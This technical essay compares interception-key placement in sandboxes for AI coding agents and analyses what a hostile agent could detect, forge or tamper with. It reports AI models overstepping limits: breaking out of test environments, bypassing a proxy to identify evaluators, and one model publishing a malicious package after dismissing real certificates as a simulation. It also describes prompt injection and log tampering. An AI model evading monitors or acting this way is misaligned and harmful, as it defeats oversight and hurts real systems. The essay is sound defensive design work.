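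Yuan and colleagues' detector scored 0.981 on a technique that disguises data with a standard encoding, one of those they left out of training. Anyone can reverse a standard encoding, but to read encrypted data the proxy would need a key it doesn't have. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with outbound network access "can still leak data the agent can read". Reading the content makes some leaks easier to catch, but it doesn't replace keeping sensitive data out of the sandbox.

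### Why Anthropic and GitHub give different advice

Two companies that publish sandboxing software for coding agents appear to disagree about whether to intercept at all. Anthropic's advice has moved towards interception. In October 2025, Anthropic warned in the security limitations of its sandbox documentation that allowing `github.com` could let data out, and left it to users to approve only trusted domains. By May 2026, *Sandboxing* also recommended that anyone who needs stronger guarantees use a custom proxy that terminates TLS and inspects traffic. The recommendation remained in October 2026, and the November 2026 version of Anthropic's deployment guide is consistent with it.

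GitHub calls its interception mode SSL Bump. The documentation lists "Running untrusted code or AI agents" among the inappropriate uses, along with shared infrastructure and security-critical production work. The list was the same in February and May 2026.

GitHub's pages are hard to reconcile on this point. *Agentic Workflow Firewall* describes the product as designed specifically for AI agents and lists path filtering with SSL Bump as a key capability. *Network Permissions* explains how to turn on SSL Bump for agent workflows and gives no warning. One example on the page with the warning starts GitHub's Copilot agent behind the intercepting proxy.

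Much of the disagreement arises because the two companies have different threats in mind. Anthropic warns about data leaving through an approved hostname, which decryption makes easier to detect. GitHub warns about theft of the interception key, which exists only because of decryption. In another version of the page, GitHub explains that malicious code with access to the container could extract the key.

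The companies also make different assumptions about the barrier around the agent. Anthropic advises keeping the proxy outside the agent's container, which depends on the agent being unable to escape. Anthropic acknowledges that a flaw in the shared operating system kernel could let code out of a container, and it suggests stronger isolation, such as a virtual machine, for operators worried about this. GitHub keeps the key in a temporary directory on the host and names container escape as one way an attacker could reach it. This caution fits GitHub's threat model for agent workflows, which requires the main protections to hold even if an untrusted component "is fully compromised and executes arbitrary code".

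GitHub does consider interception appropriate for automated build pipelines "where you trust the workload". Whether an agent qualifies is debatable. The operator may trust the company that trained the model and the person who set the task, but the agent also reads web pages and runs code from people the operator doesn't know.

GitHub's warning is best read as a judgement on one implementation, while Anthropic recommends a type of proxy that the operator must choose and secure. The two positions are compatible if the operator can keep the interception key from an agent that has turned hostile. If a single container escape would expose the key, GitHub's warning also applies to Anthropic's recommendation.

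## Who holds the interception key

Published designs keep the interception key in different places. Some generate a new key for every session and delete it afterwards. Others save a key in the user's home directory. Capsem, a sandbox for coding agents, deliberately publishes its key.

The harm an interception key can do depends on who can read it, which machines trust its root, how long the root is valid, and which sites the key can sign certificates for. GitHub warns that its firewall's key can impersonate any HTTPS site, and the other designs below don't seem to limit their keys to fewer sites.

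### A new key for each session

When a session starts, GitHub's firewall for AI agents generates a key pair and writes the private key to a file under `/tmp` on the host. Only the file's owner has permission to read it. The firewall mounts the file read-only into the container that runs the proxy, and deletes it when the session ends. The root certificate is valid for at most one day. The agent's container trusts it, and GitHub notes that any containers the agent starts inherit the same trust store. The host's programs don't trust the certificate.

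An administrator of the host can read the key too. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the design assumes a "trusted host, untrusted agent", since an attacker with administrator rights could read the machine's other secrets anyway. GitHub also lists ways the key could leak without those rights: another user of a shared machine might be able to read `/tmp`, a flaw in the proxy could expose the key, or the file may remain if the firewall is killed abruptly. A leftover key is dangerous only while something still trusts the root, so no one can use it to impersonate a site once the agent's containers are gone.

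It is not entirely clear whether GitHub ever moved the key into memory, which would keep it off the disk. In its original proposal for the feature, merged in January 2026, GitHub said the key would stay in a memory-only filesystem. The same month, GitHub's coding agent wrote *feat(ssl): add secure key wiping and tmpfs for SSL Bump CA keys* (2026). This change would have overwritten the key file with random data three times before deleting it, and moved the proxy's store of generated certificates into memory. A maintainer closed it the same day without merging.

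An automated review from later that January, which GitHub hosts, described the certificate directory as memory-backed. But it also described the proxy's container as having no sensitive files mounted, although according to the documentation the container gets the key. GitHub's threat table in April 2026 and its documentation in May still described a file protected by permissions. The key probably never moved to a memory-backed directory, although some Linux systems keep `/tmp` itself in memory.

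A key held in memory can also be exposed. OSV's security advisory *nebula-mesh* (2026) describes a program that decrypted its own CA's private key to answer a web request and never wiped it, so copies could remain in memory afterward. The advisory rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10.

Condukt, an open-source library for running agents, also creates a root for each session, valid for 24 hours by default. It runs on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. The proxy runs in a sidecar, a helper container next to the agent's workspace, and gets the key as a Kubernetes Secret. The workspace gets only the certificate. Kubernetes deletes the Secret along with the session's containers. This avoids storing the key in a shared temporary directory, but cluster administrators and any service with permission to read Secrets can still read it.

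Cloudflare holds the interception key for its customers' sandboxes. Its *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* describes a unique temporary root and key for each sandbox. The key never leaves a sidecar process that Cloudflare runs. The customer writes the handler that receives the decrypted requests but never sees the key. The customer therefore has no key file to protect, but has to trust Cloudflare to protect the key.

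### Keys that outlast the session

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can run on a developer's own computer with a local proxy. According to OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy*, the documentation in its source repository, the proxy keeps its certificate and key under `$CODEX_HOME/proxy/`, in Codex's settings directory, which is normally in the user's home directory. Interception is off by default. The proxy and the agent's network access are also off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Most Codex users therefore probably never rely on this key.

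When Codex users turn on interception, the key is on the same computer as the agent's commands. Codex normally confines commands with the operating system's own sandboxing features, such as Seatbelt on macOS, rather than a separate virtual machine. File permissions keep other users out but don't stop a program that runs under the owner's account, so the sandbox's rules have to block that access. OpenAI's default rules limit where commands can write. Users should check that the rules also prevent commands from reading the key's directory.

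Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research, has a firmer boundary between its tools and the proxy. The tools can run in a Docker container while the proxy runs in the background on the host. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes the key as the most sensitive file in the proxy's directory. Only the user's account can read the file from the moment it is created, and the key never leaves the host. Each container gets a read-only copy of the certificate. The tokens in the container are placeholders that work only through the proxy, but Nous Research warns that this protection fails if an attacker steals the key and can redirect the traffic.

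Most systems add the interception root to the usual public roots, but Hermes sets variables that make curl and Python's standard TLS module trust only the interception root. If one of these programs connected to a site directly, the site's real certificate would fail the check. Node.js would accept the real certificate because it adds the interception root to its existing list. For the programs that trust only the interception root, a mistake by a public CA no longer matters, but their TLS security depends entirely on the interception key.

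microsandbox, which runs agents in small virtual machines, saves its key in the user's home directory. microsandbox's *TLS interception* explains that all sandboxes on a host share this root by default, so that repeated sandboxes can reuse it. An operator can supply a separate root for a sandbox, or delete the files to get a new default one. Sharing is convenient for a developer who runs a few sandboxes on a laptop. It is a poor fit for a host that runs sandboxes for several customers, because one stolen key would work against all of them.

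Some tools keep their keys for much longer. A Claude Code wrapper documented on pkg.go.dev, a site for Go packages, generates a root valid for ten years and saves it for reuse. Firma's *Enable HTTPS MITM*, written for another agent proxy, advises operators to create the key once, keep an encrypted backup, and never delete or regenerate the key. Keeping the same key avoids breaking agents that already trust the root, but every backup is another copy to protect. Losing an interception key is usually a small problem, because the operator can generate another and rebuild the sandboxes. Backups matter much more for keys that encrypt stored data, because the data can't be recovered without them.

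### Inheriting a corporate root

A developer's laptop may already be behind a corporate inspection service. The laptop trusts the company's interception root, but a new sandbox doesn't, so package installations inside it fail with certificate errors. microsandbox has an option, off by default, that copies all the host's trusted roots into the sandbox at startup.

The corporate key is usually in the company's gateway or with the vendor that runs the service, so an agent that breaks out of its sandbox would not find it on the laptop. But every company machine may trust the same root, often for years, so theft of the key would affect far more than a few sandboxes. The developer who runs the sandbox often has no say in how the company stores the key, when the company replaces it, or who can use it.

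Copying all the host's roots into each sandbox also copies any that shouldn't be there. microsandbox warns that someone who can install a root on the host would gain the trust of every sandbox, but argues that an attacker with access to the host already controls the sandboxes. That is true of an attacker who is on the host now, but less convincing for a root left behind by old software, because whoever has its key may have no access to the host.

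A sandbox often doesn't need the corporate root. When microsandbox's own interception is on, its proxy on the host makes the upstream connection, so the sandbox never receives the corporate gateway's certificate. By default, the proxy intercepts only port 443, and it skips sites that the operator has exempted. An agent that connects to databases or uses exempted sites may therefore still need the corporate root. Adding that one root to the sandbox would be safer than copying every root the host trusts.

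### Capsem's public key

Capsem runs each session in its own Linux virtual machine and forces all the session's traffic through a proxy on the host. Capsem's interception key is in the public source repository and in every copy of the program, so every user has the same key and anyone can read it. The certificates the proxy makes for individual sites last 24 hours, but anyone else with the key can make certificates with any dates they choose.

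Capsem's *MITM Proxy* gives two reasons for publishing a single interception key that all installations share. First, only Capsem's own virtual machines trust the root, so the key is useless elsewhere. Second, publishing the key lets anyone verify that there is no hidden interception, whereas a separate key for each installation would make the system harder to audit.

The argument about trust is mostly sound. Someone with the key could impersonate a site to a program in the virtual machine only by getting between that program and the proxy. Capsem describes the machine as air-gapped, with a channel to the host as its only way out, so a stranger on the internet can't do that. A stranger might get between the proxy and the real site, but the proxy checks the site's certificate against the public roots, and a certificate signed with Capsem's key would fail that check.

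The remaining places to keep the key are the host and the virtual machine. Capsem's *Security Model* treats the host as trusted and everything in the virtual machine as untrusted. A program in the virtual machine could use the key to make certificates that other programs there would accept, but the design does not rely on those programs to protect the host.

The argument holds only if nobody trusts the root outside Capsem, which is harder to guarantee. A developer tired of certificate errors might install the root on a laptop or copy the trust store into another container image. Because the key is published, anyone on the network path could then immediately impersonate any site to that laptop. A separate secret key for each installation would take a fraction of a second to generate, and an attacker would have to steal it before the same mistake did any harm.

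The argument about transparency is weaker. Anyone can check who signed a certificate using the CA's public certificate, without the private key. To find out what the proxy does with the decrypted traffic, an auditor needs the source code and a way to confirm that the running program matches it, not the private key. Users can't decrypt recordings of their own traffic with the key either, because it only signs certificates and TLS derives the session keys without it.

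A fixed root makes auditing easier in one way: every virtual machine can start from an identical image, so an unexpected root would stand out. But an operator could keep identical images and still have separate keys by adding the root at startup, as microsandbox does. So what makes Capsem's published key tolerable is the isolation of its virtual machines, and publishing the key adds little to what the public certificate and source code already provide.

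### Expiry dates and separate roots

A short validity period limits how long a stolen key is useful, but only if the client checks the root's expiry date. RFC 5280, the internet standard for certificates, doesn't require that check, because its validation starts with the certificate below the trust anchor. Many programs check anyway, but Android does not. In 2021 the public CA Let's Encrypt relied on this to keep older phones working after a root had expired.

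Even where clients check a root's expiry date, a thief can do a lot with a key that lasts one day, because most agent tasks probably finish well within that time. Giving each sandbox its own root limits the damage more than a short lifetime does. A stolen key then works only against that sandbox, and it becomes useless once the operator deletes the sandbox, even if the root has years left before it expires.

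After an operator replaces a root in a running system, a client with a session ticket can still resume a session it authenticated under the old root, because resumption skips the certificate check. Another intercepting proxy has a way to discard its ticket keys when it loads a different root, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev. If the old key may have been stolen, deleting the sandbox is simpler and also removes any tickets that the agent's programs saved.

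An intermediate CA lets the operator keep the root's private key offline. The root signs a certificate for an intermediate key, and the proxy uses that key to sign certificates for individual sites. The operator can replace the intermediate without changing any trust stores. A thief who copies the intermediate key can use it until its certificate expires, unless the operator revokes the certificate and clients check for revocation.

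To keep sandboxes separate, the operator has to give each one a different root. If each sandbox instead has its own intermediate under one shared root, every sandbox trusts that root and will accept a certificate signed by any of the intermediates, so a key stolen from one sandbox's proxy can be used against all the others.

### Limiting the names a key can sign for

RFC 5280 also defines name constraints, which limit the names a CA certificate allows in the certificates below it. Suppose the operator permits `github.com` and `pypi.org`. The CA can then sign for `api.github.com`, because a permitted name includes its subdomains, but clients should reject a certificate it signs for a bank. The operator can also exclude names, which overrides any permission. A constraint on hostnames doesn't restrict IP addresses, so the operator has to exclude those separately.

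Limiting the sites a root certificate covers would suit an agent with a short list of approved sites. Hermes's proxy allows connections to ten model providers by default and refuses the rest, but someone with a copy of the key could ignore that rule. If the root certificate carried the same list, programs in the sandbox would reject any certificate signed with the key for another site, no matter who signed it. Condukt's settings for generating a root control the validity period, the tolerance for clock errors, and labels for the session and organisation, but none limits the names the root covers.

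How well this works depends on the client. RFC 5280 requires clients to support constraints on directory names, an older naming scheme, but only recommends support for constraints on hostnames. It also requires CAs to mark the constraint as critical, which means a client that can't process a hostname constraint must reject any certificate the constraint applies to. A compliant client should therefore fail to connect rather than ignore the limit.

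The bigger gap is that a client may ignore a constraint in the root itself, because the standard's checks start below the trust anchor. OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, and Go's standard library apply such constraints. Since version 112, released in 2023, Chrome has also applied them for roots that users or administrators add. An agent may use dozens of programs written in several languages, and the operator would have to test whether each one applies the constraint.

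A more reliable method is to put the constraint in an intermediate certificate:

1. The operator generates a root without constraints.
2. The root signs one intermediate certificate, which contains the list of permitted sites.
3. The operator destroys the root's private key and gives the proxy only the intermediate key.
4. The proxy sends the intermediate certificate along with each site's certificate.

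The constraint is now in the intermediate certificate, below the trust anchor, where the standard requires clients to check it. Nobody can sign a replacement intermediate that omits the constraint, because the root's private key no longer exists. The operator has to create a new root to add a site, but this is a minor drawback if each sandbox lasts for one task.

An agent that browses the open web needs certificates for sites that the operator can't list in advance. The operator can still exclude sensitive domain names, such as those of the company's login page or bank. The proxy then can't inspect connections to those sites, so the operator has to block them or let them through unread.

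### Hardware modules and remote signers

A hardware security module stores a private key and signs data on request without releasing the key. A remote signer is a separate service that does the same over a network. Either would let the proxy inspect traffic without a copy of the interception key.

When the agent first connects to GitHub, the proxy generates a key pair for the site's certificate and sends the unsigned certificate to the module, which returns a signature. The proxy then signs the TLS handshake with the site's key, not the interception key. If the proxy saves the certificate for later connections, as Capsem's does, it needs only one signature from the module for each hostname. A busy agent connecting to the same twenty sites all day would therefore put little load on the module.

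Some corporate firewalls have a weaker, software-based version of this protection. Palo Alto Networks' *Understand the "Block Private Key Export" option with three scenarios* describes a setting that stops administrators from exporting a private key from the firewall, though the firewall can still sign with it.

A module prevents an intruder from copying the interception key but not from misusing it, because requests from an intruder who controls the proxy look the same as requests from the proxy's normal software. The intruder can get certificates for any site the module is configured to sign for. The proxy generates the matching private keys, so the intruder can take those too and use the certificates until they expire. The intruder can also read everything that passes through the proxy without forging any certificates.

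The October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance shows this weakness in a different system. Trail of Bits, a security company, reports that Binance found no evidence that its wallets' private keys had leaked. Instead, the attacker gained access to the signing service and obtained valid signatures. Trail of Bits concludes that an attacker who controls a server allowed to request signatures can abuse the key without copying it.

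In that attack, one kind of signature gave the attacker lasting authority over a wallet, so later transfers needed no signatures from Binance. An intermediate CA certificate similarly lets its holder sign more certificates without going back to the module. A signer for an intercepting proxy should therefore refuse to sign CA certificates. It could also refuse names outside the sandbox's approved list, limit each certificate's lifetime to perhaps an hour, and log every request.

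These checks need to run outside the proxy, since an intruder who controls the proxy could switch them off. Trail of Bits similarly recommends that wallet operators list every service that can request a signature, record what each one can authorise, and verify the details through an independent system.

With such limits, a module makes recovery easier because the operator can remove the intruder, wait an hour for the last certificates to expire, and keep the same root. This is valuable for a corporate root that thousands of machines trust, but much less so for a root that one sandbox trusts for an afternoon, because deleting the sandbox achieves the same result without special hardware.

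### When the operator, provider and customer are different

Suppose a software company runs coding agents for its customers in sandboxes rented from a platform provider. The company is the operator, but the agents' traffic contains the customers' source code, and the provider may run the proxy. Whoever runs the proxy can read all the traffic it decrypts. Someone with only the key would also need a position on the network path, which the provider already has.

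A provider that holds the interception key can usually already read the sandbox's memory, because it runs the machine that the sandbox is on. The exception is when the hardware encrypts that memory. Interception does make the data easier to read, since it now passes unencrypted through a component built to read it, and a logging mistake or a legal demand could expose it. But if the provider runs both the sandbox and the proxy, no new party is involved, whereas hiring a separate company to inspect the traffic would add one.

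wal.sh's *Agent Sandbox Architectures*, an independent comparison of sandboxes, points to another cost. Its author found that the products that protect credentials best, from Cloudflare and Deno, also tie the customer most closely to the vendor's platform. The comparison found no general product that kept real credentials out of a sandbox on the user's own machine. Hermes now does this for many model providers, so an operator who accepts the work of protecting a key can avoid some of that dependence.

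Several inspection products let the customer supply the key:

- AWS's *Using SSL/TLS certificates with TLS inspection configurations in Amazon Network Firewall* has the customer import a CA into Amazon's certificate manager, and the firewall then uses it to generate certificates for sites.
- Palo Alto Networks' *Set Up Outbound Decryption on Cloud NGFW for AWS* describes a firewall that uses a certificate and private key stored in Amazon's service for secrets.
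- Socket's *Generating Keys for Proxy Service* tells customers how to generate the key themselves for Socket's firewall.

A customer who supplies the key can choose which machines trust the root and can later replace it. But if a provider runs the firewall, its software still has to sign with the key and decrypt the traffic, so the provider can read the data. A customer who doesn't want that has to run the proxy too, and probably the sandbox.

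Customers should also not supply a key they already use elsewhere. If a company imports the root that its employees' laptops trust, theft of its key from the agents' proxy would expose the laptops too. Creating a new root that only the agents trust avoids this.

An operator with several customers should give each one at least a separate root. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data, and a shared interception key would weaken that separation. Anthropic notes that a developer on a laptop needs less protection than a company processing many customers' data. A saved key that the agent can't reach may be enough for the developer. The company has good reason to create a new root for each sandbox and to tell its customers who can read the decrypted traffic.

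### The placements compared

The third column lists who, besides the proxy, can read the key. A host's administrators can generally read any key stored on it, so they appear in the table only where they are the main concern.

| Design | Where the key is | Who else can read it | What trusts the root | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's agent firewall | File under `/tmp` on the host | The file's owner and host administrators | The agent's container and any it starts | One session, at most a day |
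| Condukt | Kubernetes Secret given to the sidecar | Cluster administrators and services that can read Secrets | One workspace | One session, 24 hours by default |
| Cloudflare sandboxes | Sidecar process run by the provider | Cloudflare, but not the customer | One sandbox | Temporary, tied to one sandbox |
| OpenAI's Codex proxy | Codex's settings directory | Programs under the user's account, unless the sandbox stops them | Programs set up to use the proxy | Saved on disk |
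| Nous Research's Hermes | File in the user's directory on the host | Programs under the user's account outside the container | All Hermes containers that use the proxy | Saved between sessions |
| microsandbox, default root | File in the user's home directory on the host | Programs on the host with access to the file | All sandboxes on the host that use the default | Until someone deletes it |
| Corporate root copied by microsandbox | The company's gateway or its vendor | The company or vendor | Company machines and any sandbox that copies their roots | Set by the company, often years |
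| Capsem | Public source repository | Anyone | Every Capsem virtual machine | Until Capsem replaces it |

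## What an agent that can run code could learn or forge

Even without the interception key, an agent can find out from inside the sandbox that someone is able to read its traffic, and it can misuse the proxy to send requests that carry the operator's credentials. If it obtained the key, it could also impersonate websites, but only to machines that trust the root certificate and whose traffic it can redirect.

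### What threat models assume about the agent

A threat model sets out who might attack a system and what access they start with. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, treats the agent itself as the attacker, whatever made it hostile, and assumes it has full privileges inside the sandbox. The sandbox has to protect the host's programs and files from the agent and stop the agent from sending data out or attacking other systems. An intercepting proxy helps control what the agent sends out, but if the proxy's key is on the host, the sandbox has another valuable file to protect.

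*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that holds back an agent's actions until it has approved them. In the paper, the attacker is an outsider who writes a web page, repository file or message that the agent will read. The outsider doesn't control the model, but the agent may run any code, so the monitor has to be out of the agent's reach. The attacker may want the agent to leak data, use attacker-supplied values in a trusted command, make changes nobody asked for, or leave something behind that affects later sessions.

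The key belongs in the same place under both threat models, because both allow hostile code in the sandbox. They differ more on evasion, because someone who plants an instruction usually has to write it without having seen the sandbox, while an agent that is itself the adversary can explore the sandbox first and adapt.

Neither threat model is far-fetched. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GitHub's *Under the hood*, on the design of its agent workflows, assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will abuse the channels it is allowed to use.

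### Seeing the inspection from inside the sandbox

The agent can read the interception root's certificate, because programs in the sandbox need it to check the proxy's certificates. Its name or filename often reveals its purpose. The root that GitHub's firewall installs has "AWF Session CA" in its name, after the firewall's abbreviation. Nous Research stores Hermes's certificate in `hermes-egress-ca.crt` and sets `HERMES_EGRESS_PROXY=1` so that the agent can tell it is behind a proxy. A neutral label would hide little, because the agent could still see that the certificate for `github.com` came from a CA that isn't on any public list.

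The certificate doesn't let the agent sign anything, but it shows that the proxy can read the agent's requests. An agent that wanted to leak data could take that into account, so an operator should choose rules that still work when the agent knows about them. Telling the agent about the proxy can also help with ordinary work, since the agent may otherwise waste time on certificate errors.

Inspection could also make safety tests less informative, because a model that notices it may suspect a test and behave differently than it would in real use. There appears to be no published account of a model mentioning an inspection certificate or treating one as a sign of a test, though a few published observations come close.

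*What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and told it to find out how and why it had been deployed. The agent identified AISI from domain names in TLS certificates and network settings. AISI then added a proxy to conceal its internal addresses, but the agent bypassed it, connected directly to external services, and found AISI's domain name in their certificates. It also worked out that it was in a sandboxed evaluation from the nature of its deployment and what it knew of AISI's work. An interception root with the operator's name in it could also reveal who runs a sandbox.

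Anthropic reported a more relevant and more worrying case. In a test, its model Claude Mythos 5 was told to break into a fictional company's systems and that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model prepared a malicious package for PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and reasoned that publishing it on the real internet would be a real attack. Anthropic reports that the model then concluded it was still in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities securing its connections and because the date on the systems was 2026. The authorities were genuine. The model published the package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

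*ClawTrap* (2026) tested agents by altering web pages on their way to OpenClaw. In one test, the agent had to visit `google.com` and describe the page, which arrived with a fake security warning added. GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5 identified the warning as out of place and suggested possible causes, including interception by a proxy. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, tended to give the warning little weight and describe the page. The stronger models' answers evidently drew on knowledge that proxies can intercept traffic, but the models were responding to a visible warning rather than a certificate.

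The idea that an interception root could make a model suspect a test is therefore only an inference. The strength of this clue would depend on how much more common such roots are in tests than in real deployments. If 80% of tests and 20% of deployments used one, finding a root would multiply the odds of being in a test by four. If 60% of deployments used one, the odds would rise by only a third. An evaluator who wants to eliminate this clue should use the same proxy in tests as in deployment. Removing details from the environment may not help because, as AISI points out, an empty environment can itself look like a test.

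Mistaking a real website for a simulated one could do more harm than the opposite mistake. Behind an intercepting proxy, every inspected site's certificate comes from an authority the model probably wouldn't recognize. A model that reasoned as Mythos 5 did might conclude that the real sites were simulated and therefore acceptable to attack.

But the certificates may have been more of an excuse for the models' belief that they were in a simulation than a cause of it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the preliminary view that the company's models showed motivated reasoning and may have interpreted evidence of the real internet in ways that let them keep that belief. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. Such an instruction still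 applies whatever the model concludes from a certificate.

### Placeholder tokens and the sandbox's trust store

If the proxy injects credentials, the agent can read the placeholders that stand in for them. It can learn from these which services the operator has accounts with, but a placeholder sent directly to one of those services, bypassing the proxy, is useless.

A placeholder is still a kind of credential, because the proxy accepts it. Hermes's proxy doesn't listen on the office network, so someone there couldn't use a placeholder they obtained. On Linux, however, other containers on Docker's default network can reach the proxy, according to Nous Research. A placeholder leaked from one container might therefore work from another, although only for approved hosts. Tying each placeholder to one sandbox would prevent this.

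Some real credentials may remain in the sandbox. Requests to Amazon's cloud carry a signature computed from a secret key, so Hermes can't simply replace a placeholder in a header. Google Cloud service accounts present the same problem because they use a key file to obtain temporary tokens. Hermes warns the user about these credentials but starts anyway, and it doesn't check credential files that the user has mounted in the container. An operator who relies on the agent having no secrets has to check for these exceptions.

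An agent with administrator rights in the sandbox can also edit the trust store. If the operator forces all traffic through the proxy, removing the interception root only breaks the agent's own connections. The agent could add its own root, and programs in the sandbox would accept certificates it signed. But it already controls those programs, so it gains little. The proxy checks real websites against a separate trust store outside the sandbox, which the agent's change doesn't affect.

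An added root could do more damage if the operator saves the sandbox and reuses it. A later task, perhaps for another customer, would then start with a root that an earlier agent had installed. *Kairos* lists this kind of persistence between sessions among the attacker's goals. Starting every task from a clean image removes the root along with anything else the agent left behind.

### Using a credential without holding it

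Suppose a company's agent sorts the issues on its GitHub repository, and a stranger opens an issue containing an instruction to close all the others. The agent follows the instruction and sends an ordinary API request for each one. The proxy confirms that the host and path are on the approved list, replaces the placeholder with the company's token, and forwards the request. GitHub accepts the token and closes the issue, so the stranger has used the company's authority without seeing the token.

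Computer scientists call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that is tricked into using its own authority for someone else. *Kairos* applies the term to an agent that follows injected instructions, because the agent serves the attacker while staying within the authority the sandbox grants it. The proxy is also a deputy. It holds the token and can check the request against its rules, but nothing in the request shows whether the company or the stranger wanted the issue closed. Cloudflare presents the ability to authenticate any request the agent makes to GitHub as a benefit of credential injection. That is a benefit for honest work, but it also means that requests caused by a planted instruction can be authenticated.

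Hiding the token still helps, because the stranger can't copy it and use it later from another computer, or use it for requests that the proxy refuses. To limit misuse during the session, the operator has to narrow either the token's permissions or the proxy's rules.

Narrowing the token is usually simpler if the service offers suitable permissions, because the service, such as GitHub, would then refuse the request however it arrived. If it doesn't, the proxy can restrict requests instead. Cloudflare gives an example of a handler that allows only GET requests, and suggests that an agent could ask the user before the operator's software allows POST requests to a site. Read-only access can still reveal a lot. In AISI's experiment, a single API call returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct a history of the institute's research.

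GitHub's agent workflows instead hold the agent's changes until it exits. The agent can read from GitHub while it runs, but any issue, comment or pull request it tries to create goes into a buffer. Separate software then checks that the workflow's author allowed that kind of change, enforces a limit such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links. GitHub built this because an agent without any secrets could still flood a repository with pointless issues. In the example, a workflow that allowed only comments would have stopped the agent from closing anything. A single misleading comment could still get through, because the author allowed comments.

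An AI agent that can run code may also be able to sign git commits with a developer's key. Many developers use an SSH agent, a program unrelated to AI agents that holds private keys and signs data on request. Docker can make the host's SSH agent available inside a sandbox, where programs can request signatures but can't read or copy the keys. A commit signed this way has a valid signature, but that doesn't show that the developer read or approved the change. Anyone who treats signed commits as evidence of human review would need a separate key for the AI agent's work.

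The agent can cause the proxy to use the interception key, since the proxy signs a new certificate when a program first connects to a site. This doesn't help the agent impersonate anyone, because the proxy generates and keeps the certificate's private key, and without that key the agent can't use the certificate in a handshake of its own. A signing service that certified any public key sent to it would be far more dangerous, and the operator should make sure nothing in the sandbox can reach one.

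### What the interception key would add

An agent that obtained the interception key could generate its own key pair and sign a certificate for any name that the root covers. It could use the certificate against someone only if the victim's software trusted the root and the victim's traffic reached the agent, or someone working with it, instead of the real site.

In its own sandbox, the agent may have both the key and the ability to intercept traffic, but it already controls the programs there. To attack other machines, it would need to control part of the network between them and the sites they visit. An agent following planted instructions might also send the key to whoever wrote them, who might be better placed to intercept traffic.

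A forger between a sandbox and its proxy could read requests and send false replies, but would see placeholders instead of the real tokens, because the proxy adds those later. The real tokens would be at greatest risk if an intruder took over the genuine proxy, which holds them in memory. An employee's laptop does not use placeholders, so a forger intercepting its traffic would receive real passwords and session cookies.

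The harm a stolen key can do also depends on how many machines trust the root and for how long. The table compares three invented cases, the first two with lifetimes taken from real products. A root from GitHub's firewall lasts at most a day, while Hermes creates one that lasts ten years and leaves the user to replace it. A machine-day is one machine trusting the root for one day. Each case assumes that the thief steals the key on the first day and that a year has 365 days.

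| | One container, one-day root | Five containers at any time, ten-year root | 20,000 laptops, ten-year root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the thief can forge | Any HTTPS site | Any HTTPS site | Any HTTPS site |
| Names likely to be useful | The few sites the task needs | The approved sites | Email, payroll, banks, internal systems |
| Exposure until the root expires | 1 machine-day | 18,250 machine-days | 73 million machine-days |
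| Exposure if the operator removes the root after 40 days | 1 machine-day | 200 machine-days | 800,000 machine-days |

The names are the same in all three columns because none of these roots has name constraints. A constraint that the clients enforced would shorten the list. This would help the laptops most, because they visit many more sites worth forging.

A shorter root lifetime alone wouldn't reduce the laptops' exposure much. A one-year root would still leave 7.3 million machine-days of exposure, and the company would have to update every laptop each year. Noticing the theft and removing the root within 40 days would reduce the exposure far more. Even then, it would be 800,000 times that of the single container, which may exist for only an hour or two of its root's one-day lifetime.

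These figures are upper limits, because the thief also has to redirect the traffic. If 50 of the laptops were on a network that the thief controlled for one day, the thief could use 50 machine-days. Still, laptops connect through homes, hotels and airports, and each of those networks is another place where the thief could redirect traffic. A well-confined container has only one route out, through the operator's own proxy.

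The laptops' own AI agents would be exposed too. Under the default settings that Anthropic documents, Claude Code would accept a forged certificate that chained to the company's root.

### Which records the agent can influence

After an incident, an investigator needs to know what the agent sent. Any record stored in the sandbox is doubtful, because the agent's code may have been able to change it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), which tests attacks on agent software, includes a scenario in which the agent's log files are tampered with. *SideKernel* assumes that the agent has full privileges inside the sandbox, which would leave no file there safe from it. GitHub adds software to the agent's container that reports sensitive actions such as reading environment variables. Those reports can provide useful leads, but they come from the same container where hostile code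 would run.

GitHub also keeps records at each boundary the agent has to cross. The firewall logs destinations, a separate proxy logs requests to the language model, and a gateway logs tool use. An agent confined to its sandbox can't edit or delete these entries.

The agent can influence what the proxy's log contains. It chooses each request's method, URL, headers, body and timing, and the proxy copies some of these into the log. The proxy itself adds the time, the sandbox's identity, its decision, and whether it inserted a credential. An investigator can rely on what the proxy adds as long as the proxy is sound, but should treat what it copies as text written by the agent. If a language model reviews the log, the URLs could contain instructions aimed at that model. An agent can also make thousands of harmless requests to hide an important one.

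By default, GitHub's firewall logs omit request and reply bodies, even with interception on. If an agent pasted a customer's record into an issue comment, the log would show an ordinary request to an approved repository. Recording every body would fill that gap but create a store of decrypted data that also needs protection. The website's logs may not be enough to trace the comment to a sandbox, because they show the operator's token but not which sandbox used it. Giving each sandbox a different token would help.

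Hermes logs each request to a file on the host that only the user's account can open. According to Nous Research's *Egress proxy internals*, another program can follow that file and react when the proxy refuses a host or replaces a token. The container can't reach the file, but code that escaped and ran under the user's account could rewrite it. Sending each entry to a separate machine as soon as the proxy writes it would preserve the entries from before the escape.

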